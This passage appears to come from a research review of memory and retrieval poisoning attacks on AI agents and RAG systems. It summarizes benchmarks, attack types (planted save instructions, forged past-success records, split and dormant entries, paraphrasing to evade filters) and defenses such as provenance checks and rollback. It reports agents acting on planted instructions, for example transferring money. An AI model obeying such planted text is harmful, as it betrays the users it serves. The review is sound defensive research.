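In the agent-action cases where Sonnet didn't save anything, it openly refused 61% of the time, often telling the user that the document contained a planted instruction. The other models mostly ignored the instruction and answered the question. Ignoring it protects the user for the moment, but the user doesn't learn that the document is poisoned and may give it to another assistant.

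Whether an agent saves a document's false claims to memory depends heavily on the software around the model. Pulipaka and colleagues ran three models in imitations of one another's products, changing the system prompt, the memory tool and the format of uploaded documents. GPT-5.5 saved 97% of 100 false memories in the GPT-style setup, 3% in the Claude-style one and 1% in the Gemini-style one. Sonnet saved 36% in the Claude-style setup and 77% in the GPT-style one. The attack's wording may suit the GPT-style memory tool best, so the other setups could save more false memories if the attack were written for them.

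The researchers also tried 25 documents on each of four live websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. These documents had already worked in the laboratory, so the results are evidence that the test setup was realistic, but they don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

### Letting a separate manager decide

ChatGPT's model saves memories itself, using a tool. In other systems, such as the open-source Mem0, a separate memory manager selects facts from the conversation to save.

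Pulipaka and colleagues tested a memory manager that received the user's question and the assistant's reply, but not the document. A false claim could reach memory only if the assistant repeated it in the reply and the manager then saved it. For agent actions on GPT-5.5, this lowered the storage rate from 91.5% to 46.5%.

The choice of manager mattered even more. The main tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which saved the most false memories when the researchers gave five small models the same conversations. It saved 63.8%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 saved 24.3%. With GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the figures were 52.9% and 11.4%. The main results are therefore close to a worst case for this design. However, a manager that saves fewer false memories may also save fewer of the facts that users want remembered, which this comparison didn't measure.

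Hiding the document from the manager has a drawback too. If the assistant's reply treats a planted preference as the user's own, the manager can't check where it came from.

### From storage to action

To study the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the false memories, removed the original documents and started new conversations. Half of the new requests were on a subject related to the false memory. A language model chose which memories the assistant would see. The table shows the results for related requests on the five models with end-to-end figures. The first four columns of numbers cover behavior, and the last covers agent actions.

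| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Used, if retrieved | End to end, behavior | End to end, agent action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.0% | 95.7% | 45.6% | 41.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0% | 95.0% | 61.1% | 58.0% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.0% | 87.5% | 82.5% | 52.0% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 96.7% | 83.1% | 73.9% | 60.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 99.0% | 94.9% | 73.4% | 69.0% | 66.0% |

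The paper's headline range of 41.0–73.9% covers only behavior on related requests. For unrelated requests, the end-to-end rate was at most 1% for behavior and 5% for agent actions. A false memory about drinks therefore affects few requests unless the user often asks about drinks. If 5 of a user's next 100 requests are related, an attack on GPT-5.5 would affect about three of those five on average (5 × 0.58).

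The behavior figures include slight effects. Of 200 conversations in which GPT-5.5 had the false memory in its context, 54 showed some influence and 37 showed strong influence.

The paper also describes another figure, 60–89%, inconsistently. The abstract gives it as the share of retrieved memories that lead to the attacker's intended action, while the introduction gives it as the share of stored memories that the system retrieves. The results support the abstract. For related agent tasks, the system retrieved 94–98% of the memories, and the agents acted on 60–89% of those they were shown.

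The storage rates used to calculate the end-to-end figures don't always match the main results. For agent actions on GPT-5.4, the calculation uses a storage rate of about 80%, but the rate in the main results is 97% for a set of the same size. With the higher rate, GPT-5.4's end-to-end figure would be about 75% instead of 63%.

Sonnet scored low for agent actions almost entirely because it refused to store the false memory. When the researchers put that memory directly in its context, Sonnet acted on it in 60% of related tasks. A model that refuses to save a false memory can therefore still act on one that enters its memory some other way.

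The retrieval method greatly affects how often false memories come up for unrelated requests, but has little effect for related ones. With embedding search over 40 to 60 memories, the system retrieved false memories about behavior for 3–6% of unrelated requests when it returned 5 memories (k = 5) and for 34–44% when it returned 15. The higher range is only slightly above chance, since 15 memories are a quarter or more of the store. False memories about agent actions came up for at least 98% of unrelated tasks at both values of k, perhaps because instructions about files and tools resemble most requests to an agent.

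The researchers estimate that embedding search would give Gemini an end-to-end rate of 27.5% on unrelated agent tasks. The usage rate in that estimate comes from only 12 retrieved memories, which the selecting model had already judged relevant. With every memory in the context, the rate was 7%, which is probably closer to the truth.

### Four write channels

An explicit request to save is only one way into memory. Dash and colleagues identify four write channels, which differ in what prompts the agent to write and what determines the content:

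- **Explicit instruction.** Text in a document tells the agent to save something, and it does.
- **Standing policy.** The agent's system prompt tells it to save relevant information, and the agent judges that a passage qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The agent condenses a long session into notes when its context fills up or the session ends.
- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable set of steps.

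They tested six kinds of attack on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, using 3,240 cases and one model, GPT-OSS-120B. OpenClaw doesn't have the last channel. The table shows how often each agent stored the false content, how often the stored content influenced a related request in a later session, and the product of the two.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | Used, if stored | Both | HERMES: stored | Used, if stored | Both |
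|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Request that waits for an ordinary user reply | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| Fake record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
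| Harmful step in a saved procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

On average, HERMES stored about twice as much of the false content as OpenClaw, but its end-to-end rate was about eight times as high (43% against 5%). HERMES has a broader saving policy and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw, as Dash and colleagues set it up, read its memory only when it ran a search.

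Ranking attacks by storage rate alone can also give the wrong order. OpenClaw stored the delayed request almost four times as often as the direct one, yet the two attacks had nearly the same end-to-end rate because the agent rarely acted on the delayed request later.

When a false fact fit the saving policy but contained no instruction, OpenClaw almost never stored it, while HERMES stored it 65% of the time. The HERMES result contrasts with Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that hints almost never worked on GPT-5.4, but the two studies used different models and defined hints differently.

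The two groups also describe OpenClaw differently. Pulipaka and colleagues class it with systems that load every memory into the context, which would make a stored memory more dangerous than Dash and colleagues' results suggest. They may have used different versions or settings. Dash and colleagues also gave the agent emails, chat messages and web pages as text already labeled untrusted, so their storage rates may understate how often an agent that fetches such material itself would store it.

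Both studies check a single later session. Yang and colleagues follow agents through a longer series of tasks.

### Attempts in real use

The clearest real-world evidence comes from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make an assistant remember something favorable about the company, usually that it was a trusted source. The companies were real businesses in fields such as health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Free software for adding such prompts to a website helps explain why so many companies used them.

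The companies put these prompts in links rather than in poisoned documents, often behind a button labeled "Summarize with AI". Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with the prompt already filled in, so the request to remember the company appears to come from the user. The company doesn't have to get a model to obey a document, but somebody has to click. Microsoft lists hidden instructions in documents, emails and web pages as another possible route, but the trend it observed used links.

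Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the request, or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviors no longer worked. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier after a biased recommendation, are hypothetical.

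Security companies' threat models are also hypothetical, even when their details are realistic. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes one from the security firm Forcepoint. In it, an assistant reads a web page with hidden text about an "official" travel-support company, then recommends that company a month later when the user's flight is canceled. The one-month gap is part of the scenario, so it isn't evidence of how long a planted memory lasts.

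Security researchers attacked Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock to show that such attacks were possible. Dash and colleagues list both attacks among "real-world incidents". The attacks are good evidence that those products were vulnerable at the time, but not that criminals were exploiting them.

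## How long a poisoned memory lasts and how it spreads

A single poisoned document can affect an agent's actions dozens of sessions later, although usually on a small share of its tasks. That share depends on the memory software and on how much else the agent has stored. The most detailed evidence comes from MemoryDojo, in which Yang and colleagues let agents continue ordinary work after reading one poisoned text.

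### One poisoned tool result

MemoryDojo has 155 sequences of tasks in four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Each task is a separate session, so the agent starts it with only what its memory system retrieves. In the main tests, the researchers add the attacker's text to one tool result in the first session, for example to an email the agent opens, and add nothing more after that. The attacker wants the agent to take a particular action, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

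The researchers compared five open-source memory systems. A-MEM saves a note on each session and links related notes. Graphiti builds a graph of facts about people and things. Letta keeps a small core memory that is always in the prompt, plus archives that it searches. Mem0 extracts separate facts, and Memora does the same but links each fact to the session it came from.

The insertion rate is the share of runs in which memory holds some version of the poison after the first session. The retrieval rate is the share of later tasks for which the system retrieves any of the poison. The table lists behavioral reach as "runs affected" and task-level reach as "later tasks affected", both defined earlier.

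The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stay within one domain. For the "optimized" columns, another model rewrote the attacker's text to suit each memory system.

| System | Insertion | Retrieval | Runs affected | Later tasks affected | Runs affected, optimized | Later tasks affected, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 45.7% | 21.0% | 71.0% | 44.0% |
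| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 24.7% | 7.8% | 30.1% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 16.7% | 15.3% | 50.5% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 14.5% | 7.9% | 39.8% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.8% | 86.2% | 38.7% | 20.4% | 66.7% | 29.8% |

Four of the five systems stored the poison almost every time, so the differences between those four arose at later steps. When a system retrieved the original, unoptimized poison, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, except with Mem0, where the rate was 14%. Optimizing the poison helped the attacker mainly by making the agent more likely to act on it once retrieved. In Letta, the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action rose from 24% to 64%.

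The pattern of harm also differed between Letta and A-MEM. In Letta, the two reach measures were nearly equal before optimization, which suggests that the poison either did nothing in a run or affected most of its later tasks. In A-MEM, the poison affected many more runs, but only some of the tasks in each.

How often poison is retrieved and acted on also depends on the model running the agent. With the same optimized texts, Letta retrieved poison on every later task when the agent ran on GLM-5.3-Flash, but the agent acted on it in only 15% of those tasks. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved poison less often (72%), but the agent acted on it more often (46%).

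### Originals and copies

Yang and colleagues compare memory before and after the first session to identify the original poisoned entries. If a later search returns one of these, they count it as persistence. If it returns a poisoned entry that the agent wrote or rewrote afterwards, they count it as propagation.

In the invoice-forwarding example, the agent saves the email's false claim as a preference in session 1. In session 4, it retrieves the preference, forwards an invoice and saves a note that it did so. Retrieving only the preference in session 9 would be persistence, while retrieving only the note would be propagation. The agent can also retrieve both in the same session.

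Before optimization, 60–82% of the sessions that retrieved poison retrieved only original entries. With optimized text, 37–63% did. Sessions that retrieved only copies remained fairly rare, at 1–18%, but many retrieved both an original and a copy. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching entries make an instruction look like an established practice.

Copies make cleanup harder. With optimized text, A-MEM retrieved poison on 93.4% of later tasks, and 62.8% of those retrievals included a copy. Deleting the original entries but leaving every copy would still have left about 59% of later tasks retrieving poison (0.934 × 0.628). Deleting the originals early would have prevented some of the copies, so 59% is a worst case for that experiment.

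MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record that the agent saves, so poison can spread only through what the agent says, does or reads in the new session. An agent that saved its whole prompt could produce more copies, because it would save the poison again each time it retrieved a poisoned memory. Agents that share a memory can also pass poison to one another, so *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) measures exposure as the fraction of other agents whose prompts include a poisoned entry.

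### Other kinds of task, and a fuller memory

Yang and colleagues also mixed tasks from all four domains in sequences of up to 60 sessions, so three-quarters of the later tasks were outside the domain of the attacker's goal. For example, the attacker might want a bank transfer while the user is comparing rental cars. They then repeated these runs with about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation (some 500 messages) already in memory. The table shows the share of later tasks affected, except in the last column, which shows the share of runs affected.

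| System | Tasks in the attack's domain | Tasks in other domains | All tasks | All tasks, with earlier history | Runs affected, with earlier history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 22.3% | 3.5% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 10.9% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 38.1% | 6.4% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 17.6% | 2.7% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 21.8% |
| Memora | 24.0% | 3.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45.2% |

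The rates for other domains are low, but tasks in those domains are so common that they account for about a third of the affected tasks in A-MEM and Letta. A user could therefore see an unwanted transfer during work unrelated to banking.

Earlier history weakened the poison in every system, mostly because the poison had to compete with more entries for retrieval. The effect was largest in Letta. Without the history, Letta's task-level reach was still about 15% more than 30 sessions after the poisoning, while the other systems' reach declined. With the history, Letta retrieved poison on only 8% of later tasks, and the agent never acted on it in 124 runs, so the true rate of acting on it is probably below 3%. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta promotes to its core memory. Entries in core memory stay in the agent's context, but the poison seldom got there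 when the memory already held earlier history.

Most agents in real use have some history, so tests that poison an empty memory probably overstate the usual risk. When the researchers inserted optimized poison halfway through the one-domain sequences, task-level reach fell from 46% to 7% in Letta and from 44% to 32% in A-MEM, but rose slightly in Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

These studies measure duration in sessions rather than days. Sixty sessions could cover two days for a busy office assistant or more than a year for one used weekly. Real incidents provide little evidence of how long poisoned memories last in calendar time. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI took more than two months to patch SpAIware, a flaw that let outside text write to ChatGPT's memory, but this shows how long the flaw could be exploited, not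 how long any false memory lasted.

### Design choices that change the effect

MemoryDojo compares complete systems that differ in many ways, including how many items they retrieve, so it can't isolate the effect of any one design choice. *MemPoison* comes closer by putting the same 1,227 attacks into three simple kinds of store and testing ten models, with three entries retrieved per question. Without defenses, the attacker's answer appeared in 67.9% of cases when the store kept text in intact chunks, 63.1% when it added notes and summaries, and 56.6% when it split text into separate facts.

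Extraction therefore seems to help somewhat, since it can drop or break up an instruction. This fits Mem0's low insertion rate, although optimized text raised that rate from 61% to 77%. What the system returns also matters. In one MemoryDojo banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned only extracted facts, which didn't include the instruction.

Linking can instead help poisoned memories reach the prompt. In one Memora run, the search didn't return the poisoned session, but a harmless fact linked to that session brought it into the prompt. Merging has a similar risk, because A-MEM can revise old notes when new material arrives, and a clean note may become poisoned.

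Summarizing can shorten the effect by leaving out the poison, or lengthen it by leaving out a limit on when an instruction applies. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with payment instructions valid only until June 30. If the agent saves the account details without the date, it may still use that account in July, when it is the wrong one.

As a memory grows, old entries appear in fewer searches, which has an effect like forgetting. *MemPoison* tested this on Mem0 and another system, MemGPT, by increasing the history from 50 to 500 records. The attack's success rate fell by 11 to 25 percentage points, but accuracy on clean tasks also fell by 1 to 8 points because useful memories became harder to find. With 500 records, the attack still succeeded 39% to 44% of the time. Switching Mem0 to a purely embedding-based search roughly halved that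 rate, to about 21%, and improved accuracy on clean tasks.

### Entries that look harmless when the agent saves them

*MemPoison* divides its attacks into three types. The simplest is a single false entry, such as a wrong server address. The second spreads the falsehood over several entries, and the agent reaches the harmful conclusion only if it retrieves them together. For example, one entry says that a company has two servers, another says that the new one is faster, and a third gives the attacker's address for the new server. The third type is a dormant entry that matters only in a certain situation, such as a rule about who receives a copy of the monthly financial report.

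A filter that checks each entry as the agent writes it has no access to later entries or questions. The table shows how often each type of attack succeeded, averaged over the ten models.

| Defense | Single entry | Combined entries | Dormant entry | Accuracy on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Memory sanitization | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% | 93.0% |
| Check for conflicts with existing memory | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
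| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Combined defense | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The combined defense uses the conflict check, a filter for unusual entries, and a retrieval ranking that gives less weight to less trusted sources.

The conflict check removed about 90% of the successful single-entry attacks, but only 56% of the combined ones and 64% of the dormant ones. *MemPoison* calls this a structural blind spot. That seems right for combined entries, because each statement can be innocent by itself. It fits dormant entries less well, since the language-model judge removed about three-quarters of them, roughly the same share as for single-entry attacks. This is presumably because a rule about sending financial reports to a stranger can look suspicious before anyone triggers it.

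A combined attack works only if the system retrieves all its pieces together. With write filters in place, 39% of these attacks got every piece into memory, but the system didn't retrieve the full set. When it did, the pieces influenced the answer 84% of the time.

The scoring probably makes all these success rates somewhat too high. *MemPoison* scores each answer by comparing its words with the clean and poisoned targets. When two people checked the results, both agreed that 193 of the answers scored as poisoned were poisoned, but both considered another 63 ambiguous.

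### What filters cost, and how attackers get around them

The clean-task accuracy in the table is a poor measure of how much useful memory the defenses block. Those tasks rely on background records, which the conflict check and the combined defense admit automatically, so both could score well even if they rejected every genuine update. *MemPoison* shows how harmful such rejections could be by testing a control that rejects all new memories. The control cut the attack's success rate to 3.7%, but the agent then correctly answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a legitimate update.

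The conflict check looks for entries that replace existing information, so it is especially likely to reject useful changes, such as a supplier's real change of address, which resembles an attack. For the defenses with adjustable thresholds, the researchers aimed to keep 85% of genuine memories, which would still mean losing about one in seven.

Karamchandani and colleagues tested a filter called SENTINEL against their own attack, FARMA, which plants false records of an agent's past reasoning, such as a note that somebody has already validated a patient's data. SENTINEL looks for the style of such forgeries and for claims about past runs that don't match the memory store. On a health-records agent, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0% and rejected none of 326 genuine records. This result was close to a best case, because the researchers had drawn up the filter's list of suspicious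 phrases by studying FARMA. When an attacker who knew how SENTINEL worked paraphrased the forgeries to avoid its patterns, it gave no significant protection.

Fluently written poisoned entries are also hard for a general-purpose auditor to detect. In *MemMorph* (2026), a language model that checked memory entries lowered the success rate of an attack on the agent's choice of tools by 23.7 percentage points, but the attack still worked on more than half the tasks.

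Evidence on whether prompt warnings work is only indirect. *MemPoison* told every model to ignore memories that didn't help with the task, but with no other defenses, the attacks still succeeded 62.6% of the time. That instruction didn't mention attackers, so a warning that did might work better, though warnings about unreliable websites barely helped search agents.

### Comparing memories with one another

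*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) checks memories when the agent retrieves them. The model works out separately what each retrieved memory implies for the current task. If three memories lead the agent to check an email's sender and a fourth leads it to trust anything marked urgent, the system drops the fourth. It also saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson" and consults these lessons before later actions.

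A-MemGuard reports cutting attack success by more than 95%. On the health-records agent, that figure matches the drop at the retrieval stage, where the attack's success rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The share of tasks on which the attack ultimately succeeded fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retriever. The improvement was smaller on a question-answering agent, where success in one setup fell only from 48% to 43%. Against poison that arrived through ordinary queries, A-MemGuard lowered success from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini.

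The effect on normal work varied. Accuracy on clean health-records tasks fell by 12 points in one setup and 10 in another, but hardly changed in the other two. Accuracy on question answering rose in three of four setups.

A-MemGuard works best when only one of many retrieved memories is poisoned. When Wei and colleagues retrieved eight memories per task, the attack succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 42% when they retrieved two. With a single memory there is nothing to compare, and the version in *MemForm* (2026) skips the check. *When Agents Remember Too Much* adds that the method doesn't suit memories made of separate facts, because they don't provide lines of reasoning to compare.

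An attacker can also fake the consensus. FARMA writes three forged records and then ten more that cite the earlier ones. Against A-MemGuard, it succeeded every time on the health-records agent, with all three models tested. Where the agent could see other evidence, A-MemGuard lowered FARMA's success rate only slightly, from 52% to 46% on question answering and from 48% to 38% on shopping. FARMA needs repeated write access to memory, so it is not a one-document attack. But an agent that obeys one poisoned note and records what it did may create agreeing entries by itself.

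A different consensus check compares the agent's answer with and without its memory. In *SMSR* (2026), this check lowered attack success to 3.8%, compared with 8.0% for the paper's own defense, which has a mathematical guarantee. The test used an invented company's policies, which couldn't have been in the model's training data, so the check always flagged the poisoned answers. It might flag correct answers about those policies for the same reason. *SMSR* also warns that a persistent attacker can learn to pass the check.

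Checks at retrieval may also leave the poisoned entry in the store. If a check catches the entry 90% of the time and the system retrieves it 20 times, the chance of at least one miss is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰), assuming the checks are independent. In practice, a checker will often repeat its earlier judgment, whether right or wrong. Retrieval checks also slow down every query, whereas the write-time anomaly check in *MEMSAD* (2026) takes about 2 milliseconds per new entry.

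### Expiry, user review and rollback

Removing the poisoned document doesn't clean the agent's memory, as an example in *MemHarmBench* (2026) illustrates. *MemoryGraft* reports that the false records of past successes planted by its attack remain active until somebody purges or replaces the memory store.

Automatic expiry would limit how long a poisoned memory lasts, but the benchmarks described here don't test it. An agent that copies its memories could defeat a simple expiry rule. If entries expire after 30 days and the agent writes a copy on day 25, the poison lasts until day 55, and a further copy could extend it again. To prevent this, copies would have to inherit the original's expiry date. A short limit would also delete facts the agent still needs, such as a user's allergies.

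Selective removal may do less harm to performance. *MemGuard* (2026), which is unrelated to A-MemGuard, records how well each memory has worked and retires those that are outdated or conflict with others. In all 16 comparisons, agents using it completed more tasks than agents using the best competing memory system. This is evidence that an agent can discard memories without becoming less useful, but the comparisons did not test resistance to poisoning.

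The best evidence on repairing poisoned memory at a user's request comes from MemSecBench, which ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. The poison entered memory in 84.2% of cases. Chen and colleagues then gave each poisoned agent the same neutral request to repair its memory. The agents succeeded 56.1% of the time, where success meant removing or correcting the poison while keeping every useful memory that the test required. The choice of memory system changed this rate by up to 41 percentage points, so some products may make repair much easier than others.

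A user who knows exactly which entry is false should do better. In *MemPoison*, deleting the poisoned entries and rerunning the search corrected 90–96% of the poisoned answers. However, the researchers knew which entries to delete, and the agent had not gone through a series of later sessions in which it could copy them.

Rollback restores the whole memory to its state before the poisoning, so the operator doesn't have to search for copies. This removes everything derived from the poisoned document if the operator has a clean snapshot and knows when the poison arrived. It also removes everything useful that the agent has saved since. An agent that saves five useful notes a day would lose 150 of them if the poison were discovered after 30 days. An operator who had recorded which memories the agent retrieved before writing each new one could instead delete only the entries that might derive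 from the poison.

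## Checking where documents come from

A record of where text came from helps with cleanup and can also keep a false document out of a store or away from the model. Provenance defenses can act when someone tries to add a document, when the system checks the file, splits it into chunks, or ranks those chunks, and when the generator reads them. They provide evidence of a document's origin but don't test whether its claims are true.

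### Who may add a document

The earliest defense is to limit who can write to the store. Solanki and colleagues showed how widely one lapse can affect a system by adding a single false rule to their store of 60 military policy rules. The system passes three rules to the model for each command, and the false rule was among them for 17 of 20 test commands, although the researchers hadn't tailored it to any one command. A document that matches so many queries is hard to write for a large store, but these commands shared a small vocabulary about gates, vehicles and security, so a rule packed with those words matched most of them.

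Write permissions have to cover every route into the store. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), a study of agents that consult graph databases, recommends giving the agent read-only access. This stops an attacker from altering the database through the agent, but the attacker could still use the import pipeline, administrators or outside suppliers. Read-only access also prevents agents from writing when they have a legitimate reason to.

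A permission check shows only that a document came through an authorized account, and the risk that an attacker controls such an account grows with the number of writers. Suppose attackers take over 0.1% of accounts each year, at random. A store with 20 writers then has about a 2% chance of at least one compromised account in a year, while a wiki with 1,000 writers has a 63% chance.

### Signatures and lists of approved files

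A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash. An operator can list the hashes of approved files in a manifest and reject any file whose hash isn't on it. A matching hash shows that the file hasn't changed since it was approved. A digital signature also ties the file to a secret key, so the system can check that whoever signed it had that key. A file containing false information still passes both checks if somebody approved and signed it.

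Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, proves that a signature check alone gives no protection against an insider with a signing key, because the insider can change a number in a document and sign the new version. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026), a design for stores that take in documents continuously, also assumes that sources can be compromised, so it doesn't promote a new document from provisional status based on provenance alone.

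Patil's own system also checks content. It extracts dollar amounts and percentages from government documents, compares them with the same figures elsewhere in the store, and flags changes that fall outside the agency's usual update season. On 2,742 passages from US tax publications, it caught all 430 altered figures, but Patil altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, so the system always had another copy to compare. When attackers wrote the figures in unusual formats, detection fell to 69%. The false-alarm test used 100 encyclopedia passages without government figures, so it didn't measure how often the system would block a genuine change.

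Signing has the same limit in agent memory. *MutMem* (2026) describes a memory that keeps a signed record of every write. In a test with 500 poisoned passages and 20,000 attempts to save clean ones, its quality filter rejected 1,120 of the clean attempts and none of the poisoned passages. The system eventually labeled all 500 poisoned passages and four clean memories as probable poison, but it kept them in the store.

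The poisoned passages came in 100 clusters, averaging five passages each. The system saved the first passage in each cluster without a warning label, and that passage got one only after related passages arrived. A single poisoned document might therefore never have received the label.

### Labels that stay with the text

A signature covers a whole file, but the retriever returns chunks, so the system has to copy the file's source label to every chunk to use provenance later. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that current vector databases often carry little information about trust, and recommends preserving provenance through every step from import to the final answer, including summarization.

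Labeling a chunk is easy because it comes from one file, but a summary may draw on several. A cautious rule would give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source, but then a single unvetted document could downgrade every summary it contributed to. *Oracle Poisoning* proposes that future systems attach a signed history to each item in a graph, showing which event created or changed it. Current connections between agents and graph databases don't supply such records.

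### A test on building regulations

In a November 2026 master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, Yingyan He tested what happens when summarization removes labels. The knowledge base held the UK government's guidance on building regulations, split into 850 chunks. LightRAG answers from these chunks and from a graph of entities and relationships that a language model extracts from the documents during indexing. Most of the 150 test questions were about specific values, such as the minimum width of an escape stair.

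The thesis first tested the PoisonedRAG method, in which each planted passage contains the question and a false value. It used two groups of 75 questions and asked each question three times, giving 225 answers per group. With one planted passage per question, the system cited that passage in every answer in both groups, but the attack succeeded in 16.0% of answers in one group and 10.7% in the other. With five planted passages per question, it succeeded in 21.8% and 26.7%, respectively.

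These rates are low partly because the model also had correct evidence. With one planted passage, answers cited about 4.5 sources on average. The scoring was also strict, counting an attack as successful only if the answer gave the false value and omitted the correct one. The correct value was missing from 40% and 34% of the answers, so one planted passage often led the model to omit the correct value without giving the false one.

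The same scoring missed a more persuasive attack. In three further cases, the planted passage was a fake amendment dated 2026, similar to the claimed updates in earlier one-document attacks. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said the amendment had replaced the original. A typical answer attributed the correct stair width of 800 mm to the 2019 text, then said the amendment had changed it to 900 mm. The scoring counted none of these answers as successful attacks because they still mentioned the old value.

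He then tested three defenses. The provenance filter ranks chunks partly by whether they come from a file on the manifest. The graph check removes relationships that contradict a table of official values. The answer check withholds an answer unless the cited evidence supports it. These tests used a different attack, which planted five passages per question to insert misleading relationships into the graph. They therefore don't measure protection against the single-passage attack. The results table covers 72 poisoned questions and 78 clean ones, and counts refusals as incorrect.

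| Defense | Attack success | Refusals on poisoned questions | Correct on poisoned questions | Correct on clean questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |

With all three defenses on, the attack never succeeded, but the system refused about 80% of the poisoned questions and answered 17% correctly. A refusal counts as a failed attack, so the attack success rate can be low because the system often refuses to answer.

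The provenance filter worked much better. It gave a trust score of 2 to chunks from approved, unchanged files and −1 to chunks it couldn't trace to the manifest. This gap pushed every planted passage below the cutoff. In one run, the candidates included about 55 planted chunks per poisoned question, but none of the 2,876 chunks that reached the model came from a planted document.

The filter still left 5 successful attacks in 216 answers, and none of those answers cited a planted passage. The thesis attributes their success to the graph. LightRAG had read the planted documents during indexing and merged their claims into its descriptions of entities and relationships, which don't record their sources. For two questions where the attack got past the filter, the full prompt was captured three times each. All six times, the poisoned claim appeared only in the graph descriptions. Two questions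 are a small sample, but the same kind of error never occurred in 450 answers from the clean index.

The filter can't distinguish a fake amendment from a real one that nobody has added to the manifest. To measure the effect of leaving a real amendment off the manifest, He indexed one from 2026 and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 17 when it was indexed but not on the manifest, and 16 when it was indexed and on the manifest.

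The filter therefore seemed not to make the answers worse, but only because it leaked. It held back the amendment's passages, but their wording still reached the model through the graph for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be checked. In a store without a graph, the filtered system would probably have answered about as badly as it did without the amendment.

He recommends checking documents before indexing, which would stop unapproved files from affecting answers through the graph. Genuine amendments would also have no effect on answers until somebody approved them, so the accidental benefit would be lost. If an amendment changed a fire-safety rule, slow approval could cause dangerous answers.

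### Weighting documents by trust

Many document stores can't be divided neatly into approved and unapproved documents, so a system may instead give each document a degree of trust. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, base this trust on a document's search rank. They reason that an attacker will find it harder to reach first place than fiftieth, because search engine companies have spent decades fighting manipulation. Rank is at best a sign of reputation, and doesn't establish who wrote a page or whether it is true.

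With ten documents, the system answers the question from each one separately and keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents. With fifty documents, it draws 20 random pairs, answers from each pair, and compares those answers in the same way. The chance of drawing the document at rank i is

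w_i = 0.9^(i−1) ÷ (the sum of 0.9^(j−1) over all 50 ranks)

This gives the top document about a 10% chance on each draw and the bottom one about 0.06%. Over 40 draws, the top document comes up four times on average, while the bottom one has about a 2% chance of coming up even once.

The results depend on rank in the same way. On a set of news questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model, a prompt injection in one document succeeded about 22% of the time when that document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. Attacks from first place succeeded less often against RobustRAG, which compares passages without using their ranks. Without an attack, ReliabilityRAG answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the ordinary system, but the median response time rose from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds.

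Shen and colleagues also derive a guarantee that, in their example, gives the system at least a 97.9% chance of a robust answer when poisoned documents hold 10% of the total weight. A single poisoned document ranked first holds almost that weight, yet in their tests it reached the final selection for 61% of the news questions. The guarantee assumes that the genuine documents are relevant, but only 26% of the documents in this dataset contained the correct answer. The system also discards "I don't know" responses, which leaves the poisoned document with a larger share of those that remain.

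### Showing the generator where text came from

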